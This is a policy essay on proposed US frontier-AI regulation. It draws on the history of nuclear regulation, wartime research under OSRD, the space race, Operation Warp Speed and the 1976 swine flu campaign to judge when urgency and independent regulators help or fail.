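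The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The nuclear industry did partly police itself through INPO, but a regulator could shut its plants.

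Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would repeat part of the AEC's arrangement. The department exists to promote American business, and since 2025 it has run a programme to increase exports of American AI. The regulator's staff could be separate from the promotional staff, as the AEC's were after 1961, but the same secretary would be responsible for both regulation and promotion.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would appoint the regulator, a new under secretary for AI security, and would personally decide whether to suspend a model in an emergency (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, as the LessWrong essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. An official chosen by the secretary alone would find it hard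 to oppose the secretary over a popular American product.

The comparison between Commerce and the AEC has limits. The AEC designed reactors and paid for many of the early ones, so its reputation depended on them, whereas Commerce does not build AI models. Commerce also restricts exports of advanced computer chips, which shows that it can act against companies' interests when national security is at stake.

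The July bill also made promotion part of the safety test. Verifiers would ask whether a developer's precautions were good enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects its model to save a million lives through new medicines, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it will kill 50 million people. The expected deaths are 500,000, so the model would pass. In nuclear regulation, by contrast, a federal court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, though it may consider cost for safety measures beyond that. Benefits matter, as the history of coal shows. Congress could weigh them when it sets the acceptable level of risk, and leave the regulator to judge only whether a model meets it.

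Current policy combines roles in another way. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified, voluntary process for models with advanced cyberattack abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper recommends giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers. Several of these centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the agency they would be checking, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

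A separate commission would not guarantee independence either. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a reason. If the regulator were within the Commerce Department, Congress could still require Senate confirmation of its head, a fixed term like that of the director of Naval Reactors, a separate budget, and published reasons whenever the secretary overrules the regulator.

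A regulator's money and staff may matter as much as its independence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test models before release is effective only if the government has enough people to test them. It suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. According to the LessWrong essay, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts. The July version had neither, yet gave the new office 180 days to write its main rules.

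Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take eighteen months to start. The NRC opened about three months after President Ford signed the law creating it, because it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff.

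## The Second World War and the space race: did urgency speed up technical progress?

The Second World War and the space race are also the main evidence for the hopeful claim that people invent faster under pressure. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2014 that the possibility of war "focuses the attention of governments on getting some basic decisions right", such as investing in science. He gave nuclear power, the computer and the modern aircraft as results (quoted in Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth*). Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI depend on a similar claim.

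It could mean at least four things:

- A technology that a government has chosen arrives sooner.
- Factories produce things more efficiently.
- The whole economy becomes more inventive.
- Basic science advances faster.

Rapid progress in one technology does not mean that industry as a whole became more efficient. In the United States between 1941 and 1945, penicillin went from small-scale laboratory production to mass production, while the overall efficiency of manufacturing probably fell.

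### How the wartime research office worked

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee of scientists to work on weapons. A year later Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. OSRD spent about $536 million on research, less than a third of what the Manhattan Project cost. It ran the early work on the atomic bomb, then handed that work to the Army in 1943. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the office operated.

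Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's own scientists, the armed forces and allied governments. A small group of specialists turned each idea into a plan that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and time. A committee voted on the plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. His first condition was that a project help win the current war, so he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars.

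Before 1940 the federal government paid for almost no outside research except in agriculture, so OSRD had to invent a contract for such work. The contract stated the problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. OSRD could review a project within a week, and contractors usually began on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Most contracts were short, and OSRD extended them if the work went well. Several companies refused to sign at first because the government would decide who owned their inventions. OSRD then let most companies keep their patents and took a free licence for military use.

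OSRD also helped get inventions into use. It found manufacturers for trial batches and sent scientists to the front, because soldiers who tested a new device without help often misused it and drew the wrong conclusions.

Radar, which locates ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them, was OSRD's largest programme. American scientists had understood its principles before the war but lacked a good source of strong radio waves at very short wavelengths. In autumn 1940 a British delegation brought them one, the cavity magnetron. OSRD's predecessor committee set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where work began that November, months before there was a contract. By January the staff were testing a radar set on a roof.

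The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people. Its leaders had expected simply to hand working models to manufacturers, but few companies knew how to build radar. So they sent engineers to the laboratory to learn, and its researchers followed their own designs through to production. By 1945 the armed forces had bought over $3 billion of radar, more than five times OSRD's whole research budget.

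According to *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), MIT claimed in 1946 that its radar laboratory had advanced the field by 25 years in five. MIT was judging its own work, and it is hard to see how anyone could check the estimate. But radar did improve very quickly, which is good evidence that a government can get a chosen technology sooner.

### Synthetic penicillin and other failures

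OSRD pursued two routes to penicillin at once, one of which failed. The bacteriologist Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and a decade later a team at Oxford purified the substance responsible. The team could not make enough to test it properly, so in 1941 one of its leaders, Howard Florey, went to the United States for help.

The first route was to grow the mould in bulk. OSRD talked reluctant drug companies into taking part, passed information between them and arranged competition-law waivers so they could cooperate. The War Production Board found them equipment and materials. Monthly output rose from 40 million units in 1942, enough for about 40 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for about 650,000.

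The other route was to build penicillin from simpler chemicals. Nobody knew its structure, but some scientists promised results within months. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture worked on the problem, but OSRD closed the programme without a usable process. The chemist John Sheehan synthesised penicillin at MIT in 1957. The wartime work helped chemists develop improved penicillins in the 1950s, but it may have delayed the mould-grown drug, because companies hesitated to build plants that a cheap synthetic version could make worthless.

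The two routes to penicillin had the same deadline, sponsor and buyer, and companies funded much of the work on both. The companies growing mould had to enlarge a process that already worked, whereas the chemists needed a discovery. That probably explains much of the difference, although the chemists also struggled to get enough penicillin to study, and British and American teams did not share information well.

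The search for malaria drugs had a similar result. Japan seized Java in 1942 and cut off most of the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. American troops ended up using atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war. The research was still useful because it showed that atabrine was safe. It also produced evidence for chloroquine, which became a very important treatment only after the war.

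A longer failure began in 1946, when the US government started work on a nuclear-powered bomber that could have stayed in the air for days. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, but they could not build a reactor that had enough shielding for the crew and was light enough for a useful aircraft. In 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flying such a bomber, and supporters in Congress demanded faster progress. President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961, after it had cost about $1 billion. By then long-range missiles could do much of the bomber's job. The programme's funding and aims had changed repeatedly, so it never had the steady backing of a wartime project, but engineers had still not solved the weight problem after years of Cold War pressure.

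### Aircraft factories with too many orders

People usually cite American aircraft factories as evidence that pressure makes production more efficient. During the war, the factories' monthly output grew about 3.5-fold, while working hours and floor space grew only about 2.5-fold. Economists have long attributed such gains to "learning by doing", meaning that workers and managers get better with practice.

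It is hard to show that the orders caused the gains. The government preferred to buy from plants it expected to deliver quickly, so efficient plants got more orders. In a simple comparison, efficiency the plants already had would look like an effect of the orders.

The economist Ethan Ilzetzki avoided this problem by using changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more transport aircraft for landings in the Pacific, for example, orders rose at every plant that made transports, whether or not the plant was efficient. He predicted demand for each production line from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. He then checked whether the line became more efficient after demand rose.

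*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) found that urgency sped up technical progress during the Second World War, and that the gains were concentrated in plants already short of capacity. An earlier version (Ilzetzki, 2023) covers 204 production lines and puts the average gain at about a third of a per cent for each extra 1 per cent of demand. Gains over the following year were 60 to 100 per cent higher in plants that had started the war with little spare capacity. The estimate of the average gain is somewhat sensitive to method, since Ilzetzki's (2021) slides gave 0.2 per cent.

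A plant with idle machines could meet new orders by adding a shift, but one already at full capacity had to change how it worked. Full plants were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with production lines, sent more work to subcontractors, and did better at limiting absenteeism. Longer hours do not explain the gains, because after 1942 the typical plant ran its machines less and its staff worked shorter weeks.

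This is good evidence that pressure can make a factory more efficient, but the pressure came from a shortage of capacity. Every plant in the study was in a country at war, so we cannot tell from the comparison what the war itself contributed. The aircraft industry also had unusual room to improve, because the average plant had opened in 1934 and most plants built aircraft to order before the war.

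### Why manufacturing as a whole became less efficient

The results for American manufacturing as a whole are much less encouraging. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, the economist Alexander Field (2023) estimates that total factor productivity fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, or about 11 per cent in total. Between 1941 and 1945, it fell by 5.1 per cent a year, or about 19 per cent in total. Nearly half of the fall by 1945 came in the last year, when the war ended and factories lost their military orders, so the figure for 1944 is a fairer measure of wartime production.

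Field blames the sudden change in what factories made. A car plant that switched to bombers had to replace its tools and retrain its workers, then switch back a few years later. Materials were scarce, so companies hoarded them and production often stopped and started. Japanese and German attacks also cut off supplies.

He is more confident about the period from 1941 to 1948, because it compares two years in which the economy was mostly at peace. By December 1941 the United States had done barely 5 per cent of its defence spending for 1940 to 1945. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, uses this standard formula:

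productivity growth = output growth − (0.3 × capital growth) − (0.7 × labour growth)

Capital here means buildings and equipment, which grew by 6.75 per cent a year. Output per hour hardly grew. If output and hours each grew by about 2 per cent a year, which is consistent with his figures, the formula gives 2 − 2.0 − 1.4, or −1.4 per cent a year. On these figures, workers in 1948 produced about as much per hour as in 1941 but needed far more capital. The government had paid for much of this capital in order to make weapons that nobody needed after 1945.

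The figures for the war years are less certain because about 40 per cent of manufacturing in 1944 went into munitions, which had no ordinary market price. To measure output, an economist has to decide how much a new weapon is worth compared with the one it replaced. Field gives the example of the B-24 bomber and the later B-29, which cost about three times as much but flew further and carried more.

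Suppose the labour and capital needed to build a B-24 fall from 10 units to 5 as workers gain experience. The plant then switches to the B-29, which needs 30 units at first and 15 later. The inputs needed fall for both aircraft, but whether the plant became more efficient overall depends on how a B-29 compares with a B-24.

| One B-29 counts as | Final cost per B-24 equivalent | Efficiency compared with the last B-24s |
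|---|---|---|
| Two B-24s | 7.5 units | One third lower |
| Three B-24s | 5 units | The same |
| Four B-24s | 3.75 units | One third higher |

Government statisticians during the war lacked the data to make this judgement and assumed that munitions prices had stayed flat. Field instead uses the prices of consumer goods, which rose. He admits that these prices may not suit bombers but thinks the alternatives may be worse.

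Robert Gordon, a historian of American economic growth, disagrees with Field about the war. In a passage quoted by Nintil, Gordon called it "perhaps the most important contributor" to the country's rapid productivity growth between 1920 and 1970, and Field reports that Gordon is still sceptical. Peter Meyer, whom Field counts among the readers he has persuaded, raised the common objection that wartime factories hired many inexperienced workers, which could make methods look worse than they were. Field replies that experience of making cars was worth less in a bomber plant. Hugh Rockoff, who accepts most of Field's argument, suggests that the war gave Americans confidence to take on big problems. Field thinks this is hard to test, and adds that too much confidence may have led the government into Vietnam.

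Field also argues that his conclusion about the long run would hold even if wartime factories did become more efficient, because most of what workers learned applied to particular products that the country soon stopped making. This is plausible for much of the workforce, but there is some evidence against it in aircraft manufacturing. Ilzetzki found that, among plants with large wartime output, those that had been short of capacity obtained more patents in the following decade.

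It is harder to say how manufacturing would have developed without the war. Productivity had grown by about 3 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941, and Field assumes that strong growth would have continued. If he is wrong, the war did less damage to the economy than he thinks, but productivity still fell.

### Where inventors worked after the war

The strongest evidence that urgent research made a lasting difference comes from the places where OSRD spent its money. Gross and Sampat collected OSRD's contracts from the archives and identified 3,137 patented inventions that it had funded. They grouped American patents into clusters by county and field, so that communications patents from one Massachusetts county formed one cluster. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, then compared patenting before and after the war.

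Clusters with more and less OSRD funding followed similar trends until 1940 and then diverged. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and fell back when it ended, but by 1965 the county was producing over ten times as many as before the war.

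Gross and Sampat argue that OSRD chose projects for their military value, with little thought to commercial demand, rather than picking fields and places that were about to boom. The similar trends before the war support them. They also found that OSRD's contractors did not produce most of the later growth, and that later government research contracts did not explain it. New companies started in these clusters and others moved in, probably to be near skilled people and laboratories.

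This does not necessarily mean that the country as a whole became more inventive. Some companies and inventors moved to the favoured clusters from elsewhere, so part of the growing gap may be invention that would have happened anyway in another place. Gross and Sampat compared patenting in the United States, Britain and France. In the fields that OSRD had funded most, it grew over 50 per cent more in the United States than in the other two countries. Their method allows for general war damage in Europe, but America's Cold War spending on electronics could account for part of the difference. The clearest national effect was on the direction of invention, as American inventors turned towards electronics and communications.

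### The space race

In *Moonshot* (2023), the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied whether NASA's spending made manufacturing grow faster. They report that the agency's budget exceeded 0.7 per cent of American GDP in the mid-1960s and that its contractors employed about 377,000 people in 1965.

NASA gave contracts to companies that were already good at the relevant technology, and these companies might have grown without them. To find comparable companies without relying on NASA's choices, Kantor and Whalley searched American patents from before 1958 for technologies that appeared in declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. This showed which industries in which counties had specialised in space technology before the race began. They then followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

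The published version, Kantor and Whalley (2025), concludes that the programme had "only modest economic effects". The industries that benefited grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to others, but the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Companies became larger without becoming more productive. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reports that each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. Some pre-publication drafts reported larger effects, and people still cite them.

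Kantor and Whalley counted only manufacturing and left out NASA's spending on universities and its own research centres. Their results would not include, for example, a farmer's gains from satellite weather forecasts. But their study is strong evidence against the idea that the race to the Moon made the surrounding economy more inventive.

In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that the space race combined existing ideas and "just sped up" their development. He therefore accepts that urgency brought the chosen technology sooner, but doubts that it brought much else. Whalley thinks people should judge a mission by how much they value completing it.

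### How the four studies fit together

The results look contradictory only if they all measure the same kind of progress.

| Study | What it compares | Measure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilzetzki | Aircraft production lines with one another | Aircraft per unit of labour and floor space | The war |
| Field | All manufacturing with its own past | Value of output per unit of labour and capital | 1941–1948 |
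| Gross and Sampat | Fields of invention in each county | Patents | 1930–1970 |
| Kantor and Whalley | Industries in each county | Output, jobs, capital and productivity | 1947–1992 |

A production line can get better each month at building one type of bomber, as Ilzetzki found, even while manufacturing as a whole loses more from switching between products than it gains from practice. His method compares plants within the same month, so it does not capture setbacks that hit every plant equally. Field's figures include such setbacks, as well as idle factories and capital that lost its use.

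Patents also measure invention rather than productivity. An invention made in 1944 might not improve an ordinary factory until the 1960s, or at all. The period Field studied ends in 1948, too early to include most of the later benefits of wartime electronics.

The difference between OSRD and NASA is more interesting, since both paid for urgent applied research and economists tracked the results for decades. One likely reason for it is that OSRD worked on dozens of problems and its advances in electronics had many other uses, while most of NASA's contractors were developing equipment for going to the Moon. OSRD also started when the federal government funded very little research, whereas NASA added to an existing system of federal funding. The comparison is loose, though, because a cluster can produce more patents without its factories becoming more productive.

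The case that urgency speeds up progress is weakest for basic science, which none of the four studies measures. James Conant, one of Bush's senior colleagues, said that the time for basic research is before a crisis. OSRD mostly used knowledge that scientists already had, with exceptions such as the work on nuclear fission. By October 1941 its projects had involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists, who had less time for their own research. Some benefits to basic science came later. In 1945 Edward Purcell, who had worked on radar at MIT, used similar radio techniques to detect signals from atomic nuclei, an effect that MRI scanners now use.

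### Urgency and what came with it

Nobody can measure the effect of urgency by comparing OSRD's projects with one another, because all of them were urgent. They also had several other advantages, which a government could in principle provide without a war.

Money is the most obvious factor. At the height of the war, the federal government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share. Work on the atomic bomb went slowly until heavy spending began in 1942.

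The successful projects also drew on earlier science. British physicists had already built the magnetron, and the Oxford team had shown that penicillin worked. Where knowledge was missing, as with the structure of penicillin, researchers did not find it in time despite the urgency.

Rules were also looser. OSRD was a new agency with few procedures, and companies got permission to cooperate in ways that competition law would normally discourage. This removed some pointless delay but also some protections. Researchers tested treatments on prisoners and people in institutions, which ethical rules would forbid today. Any assessment of the time saved by relaxing rules should also count the protections lost.

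Finally, the armed forces were a guaranteed buyer. They told researchers what they needed, tested early versions and ordered the results in huge quantities. A company that develops a new product in peacetime usually has to find customers, who may prefer what they already have.

Urgency did help create these conditions. Before the war, many academics did not want government money because they feared losing their freedom, and officials wanted to control how researchers spent it. The threat of war made both sides compromise within weeks. It probably also made people work harder. Conant believed that people "outdo themselves" when friends and relatives are facing battle. But the effect of this extra effort is hard to separate from the effects of other factors, and the chemists who failed to synthesise penicillin presumably felt the same motivation.

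### How far the wartime model applies

Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying their results today. The research system is now larger, better developed and global, and knowledge may move more easily between places. Many later attempts to create regional technology centres have disappointed. In their account of how OSRD worked, Gross and Sampat add that much of the evidence comes from people who ran it, some of whom wanted to influence postwar policy. They think OSRD's model suits acute crises with many separate problems better than long-term problems such as climate change, where millions of private users have to adopt the results.

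A government crash programme would add less to frontier AI than OSRD added to research in the 1940s. OSRD gave scientists money, customers and freedom from procedure that most of them had never had, while leading AI companies already have investors, hundreds of millions of users and few binding rules. A government could still help where companies lack something specific, such as electricity or access to secure facilities.

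The type of problem also matters. Building data centres is closer to growing penicillin in larger tanks, since engineers know how to do it and mainly need equipment and materials. A developer short of chips also has a reason to find more efficient methods, as aircraft makers with crowded plants did. Ensuring that a very capable model has the aims its developers intended is closer to synthesising penicillin, because researchers still lack some of the basic knowledge. More money and effort could help them find it, but the wartime record gives no reason to expect that they will do so by a chosen date.

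## Operation Warp Speed: what was shortened and what was not

Companies usually need more than ten years to develop a vaccine, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*, a review of the Covid-19 effort. In December 2020 US regulators authorised two Covid-19 vaccines, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The US government had backed both through Operation Warp Speed, which its health and defence departments ran together. There are good records of which steps the companies shortened, so Operation Warp Speed is a useful test of whether an urgent programme can save time without giving up safety.

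### From sequence to authorisation

Vaccine developers normally begin with laboratory and animal studies, then test the vaccine on people in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for an immune response and common side effects in up to several hundred people. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill.

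Each phase costs more than the one before, so companies like to see good results before they pay for the next. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that the companies generally kept the usual steps in 2020 but overlapped them.

| Step | Usual practice | Practice in 2020 | Who bore the extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before the first human trial | Some ran alongside human trials | Trial volunteers |
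| Trial phases | Mostly one after another | Overlapping | Mainly whoever paid for the trials |
| Safety follow-up | At least six months before a licence | A median of two months before emergency use | People who took the vaccine early |
| Large-scale production | After good results | During the trials | Taxpayers and companies |
| Government orders | After approval | Before results | Taxpayers |

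Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The first volunteer received it 63 days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The government announced Warp Speed on 15 May. Moderna began its phase 3 trial on 27 July, and Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began theirs the same day. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

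These trials were larger than usual, with about 44,000 people in Pfizer's and 30,000 in Moderna's. In the main analysis of Pfizer's trial, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group caught Covid-19. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162 ≈ 0.95).

Much of the time saved had previously been spent waiting. One company told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time took three weeks. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1, but each first collected early safety results from a small number of people.

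The government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts Warp Speed's purchase orders at $29.2 billion, but that figure seems to come from a different count. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) gives $29.2 billion as the cost of buying mRNA vaccines alone up to March 2022, more than a year after the government dropped the programme's name.

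Vaccine production lagged behind the research. Warp Speed's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million.

### Financial risk and safety risk

The US health department's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* claimed that running steps in parallel "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". This distinction is the most useful idea in the programme. If a government pays for a factory before trials finish and the vaccine then fails, the government loses the money, but the public hasn't been given a bad vaccine.

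The claim is slightly too strong. Volunteers in the early trials took a little more risk because some animal studies were unfinished. Hurried production also caused a safety problem. In early 2021 a Baltimore plant making two vaccines at once contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's. Quality checks caught the mistake before anyone received a contaminated dose.

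The largest reduction in safety evidence was in the length of follow-up. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, the FDA scientists Krause and Gruber (2020) explained why the agency would accept a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, meaning that half the participants had been followed for at least that long. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally start within six weeks, so two months gave doctors time to notice and assess them. Krause and Gruber conceded that there was a case for waiting longer, since some of the vaccines used new technology, but thought the pandemic and long experience with other vaccines justified the shorter period.

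Authorising Pfizer's vaccine before longer-term results were available turned out well. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* reports that its safety record was still acceptable after six months. Waiting for those results would have delayed authorisation by about four months, during which Covid-19 killed roughly 250,000 Americans. Doses were too scarce to save most of them, but the delay would still have caused many deaths.

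### An independent judge inside the same department

The FDA also wanted at least five severe cases in the placebo group before a company applied, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). With too few severe cases, nobody could tell whether a vaccine prevented serious illness or, as some scientists feared, made it worse.

The two-month rule made it very unlikely that the FDA could authorise a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. News organisations reported that the White House had blocked the guidance, though two officials told KUNC that it had only been under review. On 6 October the FDA disclosed some of its advice in briefing papers for a meeting of outside advisers, and released the full guidance hours later (RAPS, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, 2020).

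The FDA had little formal independence. It belonged to the health department, whose secretary also helped oversee Warp Speed, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated reactors. But the agency had experienced scientists and the legal power to refuse authorisation, and it published its criteria before anyone knew the trial results, so weakening them afterwards would have been obvious. It also halted AstraZeneca's American trial for more than six weeks that autumn while it investigated a volunteer's neurological illness.

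### The research that came first

Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells that take up the mRNA make the spike protein found on the coronavirus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise it. No regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine before 2020, but scientists had been working on the technology for decades.

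Lalani and colleagues identify four essential advances. Chemists developed tiny fat particles that protect mRNA and carry it into cells. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman made mRNA that did not cause severe inflammation. Other researchers learned to hold a viral protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which produces a better immune response. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* reports that they had already worked out how to do this for the coronavirus that causes MERS, another respiratory disease. Finally, companies learned to make mRNA vaccines for people, and began human trials with a rabies vaccine in 2013.

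The early research behind mRNA Covid-19 vaccines took decades. The US government spent $337 million on it between 1985 and 2019, about 1 per cent of its total spending on the vaccines up to March 2022.

Warp Speed was therefore not the only reason the vaccines were developed quickly. Moderna had begun its human trial two months before the programme existed, and Pfizer paid for its own development. The government's main contribution to Pfizer's vaccine was an order of 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, told BioCentury that Pfizer had carried all the financial risk and that the government's role was mostly to provide an incentive. Moderna depended far more on public money and received up to $4.1 billion.

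### Six candidates and one target

Officials could not know which vaccine would work, so they backed several, as the Manhattan Project had backed two bomb designs. They chose six main candidates of three types, two of which were new to licensed vaccines but quick to adapt. The third was slower but proven.

The results varied widely. Besides the two mRNA vaccines, the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021. It did not authorise Novavax's until July 2022, and never authorised AstraZeneca's, although many other countries used it. Sanofi and GSK had an agreement worth about $2 billion, but the Congressional Research Service (2020) still listed their vaccine in early trials in December 2020. It then had to be reformulated because it produced a weak immune response in older people. Merck, which had received $38 million, stopped development in January 2021.

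If six vaccine candidates each have an independent 1 in 3 chance of working in time, the chance that at least one will work is about 91 per cent (1 − (2/3)^6). But all six Warp Speed vaccines targeted the spike protein, so their chances were not independent. If there had been a 1 in 5 chance that this was the wrong target, adding more such candidates could not have raised the chance of success above 80 per cent. Earlier coronavirus research had made that common-cause failure unlikely.

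### Harms too rare for the trials to find

With 19,000 vaccinated volunteers, a trial has about an 85 per cent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000. For a side effect that affects 1 in 100,000, the chance is 17 per cent.

Severe allergic reactions appeared soon after vaccination began. Early reports put the rate at 11.1 cases per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. Most reactions began within 15 minutes of the injection, so clinics could watch people and treat them. In April 2021 officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women among nearly 7 million recipients developed a dangerous clotting disorder. The mRNA vaccines turned out to cause heart inflammation in some young men. The risk was highest in boys aged 16 and 17, at about 1 in 10,000 after a second dose of Pfizer's.

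A slower programme with trials of the same size would probably have missed these harms too, because the trials included too few people at risk to reveal them. But the faster rollout meant that more people received the vaccines before doctors noticed the harms. Limiting that exposure depended on a reporting system that could find a handful of cases among millions of people, and on officials willing to act on them.

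### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and other soldiers on the base had caught it. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate nearly everyone in the country. Vaccinations began on 1 October, but no epidemic occurred.

Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) identified 1,098 patients who had fallen ill between October and January, 532 of whom had recently received the vaccine. Some of the 532 would have developed the syndrome anyway, and the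 paper estimated slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* lists 25 reported deaths among the cases.

The 1976 vaccine had no benefit to outweigh its rare side effect, but the same risk would have been acceptable in a real pandemic. By early February 2021 Covid-19 had killed about 1 in 740 Americans, so a vaccine against it with that side effect would still have been well worth taking.

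*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start. Making the vaccine and giving it to everyone were separate decisions, and only the first was urgent in March. The government could have made and stored the doses, which risked only money, and waited for signs that the virus was spreading before risking people's health by vaccinating them.

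Sencer and Millar (2006), who had helped lead the campaign, defended it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They argued that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, and that the benefits would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré if the virus had spread. Flu can also cross a country faster than clinics can vaccinate it, which is a fair argument for starting early. But that argument gets weaker with each week without new cases, and officials had not decided in advance what would make them stop.

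### A Warp Speed for AI safety

The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) applies the name to AI in general. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* includes a proposal that is closer to Warp Speed than to the Manhattan Project. Leading AI companies would disclose their plans to the government in confidence and develop shared safety protocols. In 2020 the government similarly arranged common trial protocols and a shared network of test sites so that researchers could compare the vaccines.

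Such a programme would need a measurable endpoint. Vaccine researchers agreed beforehand to count confirmed cases of Covid-19, and the FDA wanted a vaccine to prevent at least half of them. The *Examiner* article acknowledges that AGI is hard to define, and even a good definition would only help people tell when developers had built it, not whether it was safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government project keep assessing whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people. That is the right thing to assess, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Researchers still disagree about whether critics have refuted some of the best-known proposals for controlling such systems.

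Defensive work is easier to measure. Suppose a government wants a tool that repairs security flaws in widely used software. Testers could plant flaws, keep them secret, and count how many the tool fixes without breaking anything else. The government could promise to buy any tool that passes this test, as the US government did with Pfizer's vaccine, and pay nothing if none does.

An independent judge is also easier to arrange for a tool like this than for the most capable models. A public laboratory could hold the secret tests and publish the pass mark before any company entered. For the most capable models, the United States has no agency like the FDA with the legal power to refuse a release, and a new agency would take time to build the FDA's expertise.

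Developers already have programs that monitor AI agents and methods for protecting model weights, and more money could pay for testing several of them at once. But no method for giving a far more capable model the right aims is as close to working as mRNA vaccines were in January 2020. The better precedent for that problem is the $337 million of research before the pandemic, which governments could copy now at little cost. Any defence would also need continued funding, because models keep changing. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises the vaccine programme for being temporary and too specific to Covid-19 to prepare for later threats.

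Even a well-funded safety programme could not gather some kinds of evidence more quickly. The FDA could justify two months of follow-up because doctors knew when harmful reactions to vaccines usually begin. Nobody has comparable data on how long a new AI model must be in use before its serious faults appear, so any fixed waiting period would be largely a guess.

Financial risk is also harder to separate from safety risk for AI models than for vaccines. Untested vaccine is harmless until someone uses it, so a government can safely produce it early. Training a very capable model before knowing how to control it already creates some of the danger, because thieves could steal the weights or the model could cause harm during testing. A government could safely pay in advance for secure data centres, test equipment and defensive tools, but not for training the model itself.

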